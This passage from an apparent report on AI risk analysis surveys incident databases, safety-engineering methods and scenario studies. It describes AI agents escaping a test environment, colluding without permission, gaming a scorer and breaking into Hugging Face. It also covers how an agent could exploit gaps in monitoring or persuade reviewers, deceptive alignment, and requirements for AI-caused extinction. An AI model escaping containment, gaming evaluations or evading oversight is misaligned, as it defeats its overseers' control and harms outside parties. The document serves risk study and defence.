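Incident databases start from harms that have already happened. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit reports, mostly from the news, and volunteer editors group those about the same event. By January 2025 it had 869 incidents based on 4,406 reports. The OECD's monitor automatically collects news stories and labels each event an "incident" if harm occurred or a "hazard" if harm was only possible. Two of the nine published frameworks that the MIT team added in December 2025 were also based on incidents, one on 499 involving generative AI and the other on 135 involving chatbots.

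The AI Incident Database has 988 incidents coded automatically under the MIT causal taxonomy. Of these, 97% were coded as occurring after deployment, compared with 62% of the entries from frameworks. Part of the gap arises because the timing of a news event is usually clear, while a quarter of the framework entries were coded "other". Excluding "other" narrows the gap to 98% versus 83%.

Rao and colleagues compared recorded harms with the risks that researchers and developers name. To find the risks developers name, they collected model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of these sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left in the template's placeholder text. After removing duplicates, they used a language model to extract the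 risks and edited the results by hand. The resulting AI Model Risk Catalog lists 2,863 distinct risks.

They then sorted three sets of data into the MIT domains: all 37,401 risk mentions in the model cards, including duplicates; the 967 risks then in the MIT repository; and the 869 incidents.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or safety failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
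| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly described problems they could see while testing a model, such as biased output or errors on long texts. They rarely mentioned how other people might misuse it. One video model's card listed the risk "outputs realistic faces" but did not mention fraud, although fraud, scams and manipulation account for 15% of the recorded incidents.

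Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers on malicious use. It is weaker for researchers, since 17% is not far below 22%, and the shares have to add up to 100%, so more attention to one domain means a smaller share for the rest. Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps differently depending on their direction. They call it a blind spot when researchers mention a harm less often than it appears in the news, as with fraud. When researchers mention a harm more often, as with inequality or the concentration of power, they call it foresight, because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace to an AI system.

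Recorded incidents can show that a list of risks is missing something, since a single recorded fraud proves that AI-assisted fraud happens. But a lack of recorded incidents is a poor reason to remove a risk from the list. The absence of news stories about the concentration of power, for example, proves very little.

### Coding the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several of its models, AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) dates the event to 11 July and links to 12 company statements and press reports. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700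 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The event is a good test of the MIT taxonomy because it is well documented, and yet every field is open to argument.

| Field | Best fit | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment or "other" |
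| Subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals | Multi-agent risks |

Coders are supposed to record whichever entity their source presents as the main cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", which points to "AI". But one press report in the database is about two employees who had warned executives about security months earlier and been ignored, so a coder working from that report could reasonably choose "human".

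Intent is harder to code because the definition refers to the expected outcome of pursuing a goal without specifying whose goal. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, so by its goals the break-in was unintentional. But the agents were pursuing a goal of their own, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway. "Intentional" seems the better choice. If coders judged an AI's actions by its developer's wishes, they would count nearly everything a rogue AI did as unintentional. They would then group it with another case in the AI Incident Database, in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

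None of the options in the timing field fits this event well. The MIT team takes deployment to mean use by end users rather than just by developers. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, which makes the event "pre-deployment". But a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, the victim was an outside company, and the database's record lists OpenAI as the "deployer" of the system. A coder could also choose "other", on the grounds that the event involved both phases.

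The same problem arises with another case in the AI Incident Database, from 30 July 2026. A research model that Anthropic was evaluating reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised a real company's application. The taxonomy seems designed for flaws that arise during development and cause harm later. Two timing fields would help, one for when the hazard arose and one for when the harm occurred, with "during testing" as an option in both. The distinction matters in practice because a company can't rely on pre-release testing to prevent harm that the testing itself causes.

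The best fit for the break-in in each field gives the combination of AI, intentional and pre-deployment. That combination accounts for under 2% of the framework entries, so the frameworks had rarely covered events of this kind.

The subdomains fit better. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers the cheating, and its definition mentions reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in ways its developers did not intend. "Multi-agent risks" covers the cooperation, since the MIT team's description includes agents that collude to get around safeguards. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" would fit too. The cyberattack subdomain fits less well because it belongs to the domain for malicious actors, and nobody involved was using the agents to attack Hugging Face.

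The repository has a category for every important part of the event, but a coder has to choose one and leave out the rest. The AI Incident Database's copy of the taxonomy has only 23 subdomains because it lacks the one for multi-agent risks. The attack involved hundreds of AI agents, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), whose summary is machine-generated, attributes it to a single "autonomous AI agent". Someone who searched either source for cases of AI agents working together could easily miss this one.

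### What incident records leave out

The break-in became public because Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant it was. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, there might be no public record. The Decoder reported that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. The small number of pre-deployment cases in the AI Incident Database (22 out of 988) may therefore reflect what journalists can see more than how often things go wrong in testing.

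Incident counts are distorted in other ways. Editors of the AI Incident Database group similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported, so a type of scam with thousands of victims may count as one incident. Harms with an identifiable victim and a clear date are more newsworthy than a slow loss of jobs or autonomy. Counts can also rise because more people are using AI or more reporters are covering it, without any change in the risk per user.

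No database can include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which is a more serious problem for the study of catastrophic risk. As with Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, a few years without such an event are only weak evidence of how likely it is. Recorded harms also don't show how bad an event could have been. The OECD's monitor labels the harm from the break-in as economic or property damage and reputational damage, as it might for an ordinary data breach.

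OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It showed that AI systems can escape their restrictions, cooperate without permission and act against outsiders, as many scenarios for loss of control require. The same scenarios usually also require the systems to withstand a determined effort to stop them. Here OpenAI was able to shut down the test runs and lock away the main model, and analysts have no precedent for estimating whether a more capable system could withstand such an effort.

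## Finding hazards with safety-engineering methods

Catalogues and incident databases contain only hazards that somebody has already written about. Safety engineers instead work through a description of a particular system using a fixed procedure, which can reveal hazards that nobody has reported. AI companies have been slow to adopt these procedures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method.

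### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an outcome the analyst wants to avoid, the "top event", and works backward to its causes. Under each event, the analyst writes the immediate causes and joins them with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst stops at basic events, which she doesn't break down further, and gives each one a probability.

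In a simple example from *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), any of three events can make a drone crash into a person: a damaged rotor (70% likely), a miscalculation (20%) or lost messages (50%). If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies the chances that each one does not happen (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12%) and subtracts the result from 100%, which gives an 88% chance of a crash. Adding the three probabilities would give 140%, which is impossible.

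A fault tree for an AI deployment also needs AND gates, because the deployment usually has safeguards. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its computer systems for one project. The top event is a harmful change that nobody stops. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Harmful change goes through (AND)
  - The agent attempts a harmful change (OR)
    - A user asks for one: 10%
    - The agent makes a mistake: 10%
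  - The automatic monitor misses it: 10%
  - The human reviewer misses it: 10%

If the four basic events are independent, the calculation is short:

P(attempt) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

P(top event) = 0.19 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0019, or 0.19%

The tree also yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. This tree has two, each combining one reason for the attempt with the failure of both safeguards. Analysts then examine the cut sets for size, likelihood and common causes, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes. Small sets deserve attention because fewer things have to go wrong.

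A fault tree covers only the outcome at the top, so analysts have to think of each catastrophe before they can draw its tree. Standard gates also ignore timing, so analysts have to count a monitor that raises the alarm an hour late as having either worked or failed. Some newer variants add gates for the order of events.

### When safeguards fail together

The 0.19% figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single underlying problem makes several parts fail. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes this from a common-mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. A failure can be both common-cause and common-mode.

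Suppose the monitor and the reviewer both rely on the same log of the agent's activity, and 5% of the time the log is incomplete, so neither can detect the harmful change. For a fair comparison, each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so it fails about 5.3% of the time when the log is complete.

P(both fail) = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053) ≈ 0.053

P(top event) = 0.19 × 0.053 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0%

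The risk is now five times as high, even though neither safeguard has become worse. Testing each one separately would not reveal the problem, because both would still score 10%. The cut sets do reveal it, because an attempt and an incomplete log are now enough by themselves.

| Arrangement | Chance of an unstopped harmful change |
|---|---|
| Two independent safeguards | 0.19% |
| Two safeguards that share the log | 1.0% |
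| Three safeguards that share the log | 0.95% |
| Two safeguards, with a log that is always complete | 0.05% |

A third independent safeguard would have cut the original risk tenfold. Adding one that relies on the same log as the others barely reduces the risk, while repairing the log cuts the risk by about 95%. This matters for companies that use one copy of an AI model to check another's work, because the copies probably miss the same errors.

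### Event trees

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event. The analyst lists the safeguards and responses in the order they would act, and splits the path at each one according to whether it works.

Suppose the harmful change has gone through, and staff notice such changes within an hour 80% of the time. They fail to reverse the change 5% of the time when they notice it within the hour, and 50% of the time when they notice it later. The chance of lasting damage is then (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 14%. Late discovery happens in a fifth of cases but accounts for more than two-thirds of the lasting damage, so faster detection would probably help more than better repair tools.

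Each complete path is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

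Event trees grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 paths. They also need a clear starting point. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using them in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no triggering event.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's components or functions. For each, the analyst records how it could fail, why, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI model's alignment training. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

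FMEA is good at finding single points of failure. In the deployment example, an analyst filling in the row for the activity log would have to ask what happens when the log is incomplete, and would see that neither safeguard can detect activity missing from it. Someone drawing a fault tree could easily overlook this. But because FMEA examines components one at a time, it tends to miss harms that require two separate failures and harms that occur when no component fails.

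An extended version, FMECA, ranks the failures. Analysts typically rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a "risk priority number". If the ratings run from 1 to 10, a catastrophic failure (10) that is very rare (1) gets the same number as a nuisance (2) that is fairly common (5), provided both are equally hard to detect. Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" for the same reason. Multiplying ratings has the added problem that a severity of 10 doesn't mean five times as much harm as a severity of 2.

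### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram places one critical event in the middle. The left side shows a fault tree of its causes, with preventive barriers, and the right side shows an event tree of its consequences, with measures that limit the damage. The diagram shows the whole route from cause to harm in a single picture that people outside engineering can read.

A bow-tie has the weaknesses of both trees, and it can make barriers look more dependable than they are. Touzet and colleagues sketch one around the event "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". They list human-in-the-loop oversight on the right, among the measures that should limit the damage. But if people have already lost effective control of the agent, their oversight has probably failed too. An analyst should check whether each barrier on the right would still work after the event in the middle has happened.

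### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Her central idea, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that are each working as designed.

The analyst first lists the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than usual: a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. The analyst then takes each command and looks for ways it could be unsafe. For the command "the reviewer stops the agent", there are four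 possibilities to consider:

- The reviewer does not stop the agent during a harmful change.
- The reviewer stops it halfway through an essential repair.
- The reviewer stops it after the damage is done.
- The reviewer stops it, but lets it restart before anyone has found the cause.

Finally, the analyst asks why each of these unsafe commands might occur. The reviewer might act too late because the log updates only once an hour. Nothing has broken, so an FMEA that looked only for broken parts would miss this problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about loss of control, noting that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. An STPA produces a list of unsafe commands, the reasons for them, and safety requirements that would prevent them.

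STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Rismani and colleagues (2022) note in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* that it does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood. It can therefore produce a long list of requirements without showing which ones matter most. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards.

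### What STPA has found in AI companies

Rismani and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 and found that FMEA and STPA could help in principle. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it as unclear whether anyone had used them in practice. Rismani and colleagues later applied STPA to case studies of narrow AI systems.

Mylius then applied it to a frontier model. His scenario, which came from an existing sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough), involves an AI agent that does research inside an AI company while other models and a human auditor watch it. He found several kinds of cause that could undermine the safeguards:

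- organisational: commercial pressure delays a shutdown, and security staff lack the authority to insist;
- human: the agent persuades the auditor to approve work that he would otherwise find suspicious;
- technical: a bug makes a safeguard ineffective;
- feedback: nobody checks whether that safeguard worked.

Mylius concludes that unstructured methods may miss such causes. The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. He began with a ready-made list of 18 hazards and followed up only one, so STPA found new causes of a known hazard but no new hazards. The safety case he compared it with was never meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things. A better test would have two teams analyse the same system, with only one using STPA. Google's experience is more encouraging. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the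 reliability of the company's services and found several defects. Google judges that knowing about them would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents.

Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, working from published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. They added two related methods to STPA. The first, STECA, finds gaps in early plans for a system. It produced about 50 findings, many about who is in charge. The documents named nobody responsible for four important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. They described the rules limiting what agents can do, but not who writes them. They also named someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody who could scale it back.

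The second method, FRAM, traces how ordinary variations in daily work can add up. The FRAM analysis suggested that routine shortcuts could gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. The STPA analysis highlighted delays, because a valid order to stop an agent is useless if it arrives after the agent has finished.

The strongest argument for these methods is that tests of a model's behaviour would reveal none of this. The findings about responsibility are based on public documents, though, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have people in these roles without saying so. Still, missing feedback can be a real problem inside a company. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's leaders did not realise the significance of what one of their teams had seen.

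Mylius also hopes that AI models could do much of the analysis, because STPA breaks it into small tasks that people can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a tool of this kind and found hazards in the tool itself. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, or the tool could email a report before anyone resolved its errors.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

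Engineers call the wider practice of combining such methods with numbers probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, built a version that doesn't need a list of components. Assessors work through a list of "aspects" in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or acting autonomously;
- domain knowledge, such as biology or software engineering;
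- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings let it do, such as using tools or running at great speed;
- impact domains, where the harm occurs, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

For each aspect, assessors imagine it raised to the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both competent and incompetent behaviour, a distinction that Chin also uses. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects, because one aspect can make another more dangerous, as when a system with cybersecurity knowledge also has privileged access to a network.

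Assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect through a hazard and intermediate steps to the harm. They can work forward with event trees or backward with fault trees. A list of 26 "propagation operators" helps them think about how harm spreads. In one example, an AI system makes biased medical diagnoses. The errors accumulate with use, spread as other hospitals adopt similar models, and become entrenched as doctors come to rely on the models.

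To estimate likelihood, assessors break a pathway into steps and multiply. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(scenario) = P(*C*) × P(*M* | *C*) × P(*H* | *M*)

Here *C* means that the system has the dangerous capability, *M* that someone misuses it, and *H* that the misuse leads to harm. The vertical bar means "given that". If the three values were 50%, 4% and 10%, the scenario would have a probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The formula fits misuse, and an accident would need different steps. Assessors can also use evidence from other tests to inform a step. For example, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, assessors could use this as partial evidence for the step of evading safeguards.

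Assessors record a likelihood of 1 in 500 as a band, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. They use bands because exact figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. There are nine bands, and most span a factor of ten. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a fixed table converts the band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9. The columns below show three of the nine bands.

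| Severity (minimum deaths) | 1 in 10 or more likely | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 700 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.5 million | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 500 million | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Deaths are one measure of severity, alongside others such as economic and environmental damage. The table gives rare catastrophes considerable weight, but it is coarse. A 1-in-10 chance of 40,000 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 500 million both score 8, although the expected deaths are 4,000 for the first and 50,000 for the second. The likelihood scale also has no band for a probability of 1 in a billion, because its second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million and its lowest begins at 1 in a trillion.

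The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of a total. This prevents double counting, but a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same headline result as a system with fifty. A separate table counts the scenarios. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate, so the results should lean towards caution.

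Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the framework produces a "potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios". The objection is reasonable because the published taxonomy has 61 aspects, which make 1,830 possible pairs, and each pair could lead to several pathways. Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallower versions, and the one they recommend for standard use mainly assesses 10 groups of aspects, or 45 pairs. They also tell assessors to put the most severe threats first, guided by their own judgement and by prominent threat models in the literature. That is sensible, but assessors short of time will tend to pick the scenarios everyone already discusses, which is part of the problem that a systematic search was supposed to solve.

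Wisakanto and colleagues argue for breadth because "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues prefer to model a few representative scenarios in detail. Breadth seems better for finding hazards, since nobody can model a scenario they haven't thought of. But the workbook for Wisakanto and colleagues' framework was still an early version in its first user tests when they published it, so there was little evidence that separate teams would find the same hazards or reach similar scores.

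### Systems whose parts nobody fully knows

All these methods face a more basic objection. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This assumption holds for a pump, because engineers designed it and know what each part does. Developers instead "grow" an AI model by training it on data, as Touzet and colleagues put it, and have no blueprint of its internal logic. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analysing an AI model to analysing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

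The objection is strongest against an FMEA of the model itself, since nobody can list the parts of a neural network and say what each one is for. It is weaker for the system around the model, because the company knows which tools it has given the agent, who reviews the agent's work and who can shut it down. An analyst can treat the model as a single box and study everything connected to it. Even so, *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks.

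An analyst can deal with an unpredictable box by assuming the worst about it. In the deployment example, the analyst would set the chance that the agent attempts something harmful at 100% instead of estimating it. With the shared log, the chance of an unstopped harmful change then rises from 1.0% to 5.3%. The 5.3% figure depends only on the safeguards, which people can inspect and test.

But even the 5.3% figure is correct only if the agent does not affect how often the safeguards fail. A capable agent might notice when the log is incomplete and act only then, or persuade the reviewer to approve its work. The failure rates would then depend on the agent's abilities, and rates the company measured with an older model would be too low for a newer one.

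The diagram may also be wrong, because a control structure shows only the connections its designers know about. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the designers believed the agents were isolated from one another. An accurate diagram of the intended system would therefore have shown no link between them, but the agents communicated anyway. An analyst could still have caught this by asking, for every pair of boxes with no line between them, what would happen if they were connected.

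## Scenario analysis

Safety engineering works best on systems that people can diagram. Many routes to catastrophe also involve governments, markets and rival companies, for which nobody has a reliable diagram. Analysts study these routes by writing scenarios, which are accounts of how the future might go. They use four main methods.

| Procedure | Where the analyst starts | What the analyst ends up with |
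|---|---|---|
| Contrasting futures | The largest uncertainties | Several very different futures |
| Single narrative | The present | One detailed story |
| Backward reasoning | An assumed outcome | Conditions that the outcome requires |
| Role play | A situation and a cast of players | Decisions that people made under pressure |

Governments often use "scenario" loosely, for a picture of the world at some future date, whether or not anything goes badly wrong in it.

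### Contrasting futures

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set of AI futures in 2023 with more than 70 experts. According to its report *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team began with five important and very uncertain factors: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each factor they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each one up as a narrative.

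The 2026 update rewrote all the narratives, added job losses as a sixth factor and scored each factor from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Safety and disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are mostly secure, and many new jobs appear |
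| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems are generally safe, but many people lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios includes new action by the UK government, so officials can test a proposed policy against each one. The results depend on which combinations of capability, security and other factors the set includes. Both scenarios with mid-level capability have good security, and the one with the highest capability has poor security. An official who used only this set would never test a policy against AI that matches most people's abilities and escapes its operators' control. Some gaps are unavoidable, since six factors with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations. The Office also warns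 that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents scenarios that differ mainly in the speed of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It combines interviews, published research and extrapolated trends, and adds eight variants with names such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI".

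Neither the OECD nor the British team gave probabilities, but choosing which futures to include is already a judgement about likelihood. The OECD treated a plateau as plausible, and in its lowest scenario AI stays at roughly its late-2025 level until 2030. The British set, published four months later, leaves a plateau out, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. By the time it appeared, AI had already moved past the OECD's plateau. Including five scenarios in a set also doesn't imply that each has a 20% chance. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, chose the five in *The future of AI* partly because they were thought-provoking.

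### One detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in great detail. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team took this approach because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

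In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 the agents make its algorithms improve 50% faster, and by January 2027 a newer model triples the pace. Rivalry with China discourages caution, and superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner recounts in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the other, a committee in control of a superintelligent AI uses its power mostly well. The team wrote this ending later because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

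Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year, not their median, the date by which they saw a 50% chance of arrival. The median can be years later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035, respectively. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the two men expected.

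So much detail lets people check the story against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed, depending on which measures they included. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The next section, in which China's government merges its AI projects into one national effort, had not come true. OpenAI and Anthropic also had weaker security than the story gave OpenBrain.

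This is a good record for a forecast of its kind, but it covers the easier part of the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that the scenario becomes much less predictable once AI speeds up AI research. Accurate predictions for 2026 provide evidence about the pace of progress but hardly any about whether a superintelligent AI would turn against people.

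### Reasoning backward from extinction

An analyst can reason backward by assuming that an outcome has happened and asking what must have been true beforehand. A fault tree also works backward, but unlike this method, it needs a specific system. The clearest AI example is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study from RAND, an American research institute. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes how he carried out the study with an engineer and a mathematician.

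*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) tries to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis rests on the view that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all. A single convincing counterexample would refute it. The report considers only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether one would try. It defines extinction as the death of every human being, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors would not count.

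They examined three means:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. Extinction would therefore require almost total lethality, and then further action against communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.
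- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places. Deliberate, large-scale release of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of geoengineering as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but the team were unsure what AI would contribute to it. In another scenario, AI had a role but the threat of extinction was unclear. The hypothesis was therefore neither cleanly refuted nor confirmed. Because it included the word "conclusively", a scenario that the team merely failed to rule out did not refute it.

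Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating with no people left to maintain it.

This list is probably the most useful part of the study. People can look for each of the four items in real systems, and try to prevent any system from having them all, without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. Vermeer thinks developers might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The first item is also easier to meet than it sounds. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the AI kills people to get land for its own projects.

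The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a very advanced AI would have no reason to restrict itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. This is Kaplan and Garrick's problem of the incomplete list. Showing that two or three methods are difficult doesn't show that extinction is difficult in general, and the RAND team accepted that a capable adversary might combine several. However, one commenter pointed out that the Observatory did not propose a fourth method.

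Their other objection concerns the outcome RAND chose. People who seize power rarely kill everybody first. When German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then do anything else at its own pace. The Observatory's figure of about 0.01% of the population killed is a poor guide to how many deaths a takeover requires, because the Dutch also faced an invading army and the threat of more bombing. But the objection to RAND's choice of outcome is right. If RAND had reasoned backward from a permanent loss of control, the list of requirements would probably have been shorter, because an AI that kept people alive would not need to survive without them or have an objective to kill them.

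### Role-played exercises

In a role-played exercise, different people decide what each government and company will do, often with conflicting aims and too little time, whereas a written story has a single writer deciding for all of them. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies and choose in each round what to research and which policies to pursue. A facilitator then works out the consequences.

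*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to make them hold.

These patterns are good prompts for planners, but the 43 games are not independent samples of possible futures, because the same designers wrote the rules each time. If the rules reward whoever builds advanced AI first, players will tend to race, so the frequency of races mostly reflects the rules. Players also know that nobody will die, so they may act differently than they would in a real crisis.

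Exercises are more reliable for finding missing safeguards. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of RAND exercises called "Day After AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human-level abilities. For a scenario named "Viral Uplift", the report proposes capabilities that the US government should have, including better biological surveillance and early warning, along with playbooks for using them. Such a finding can be sound even if the scenario never happens, because if no participant can say who would detect an outbreak, that gap already exists.

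### Why detail persuades

A good scenario can show that a route to catastrophe has no obvious gap, or that a safeguard is missing somewhere along it. It doesn't indicate how likely the route is, though readers forget this more easily the better the scenario is written.

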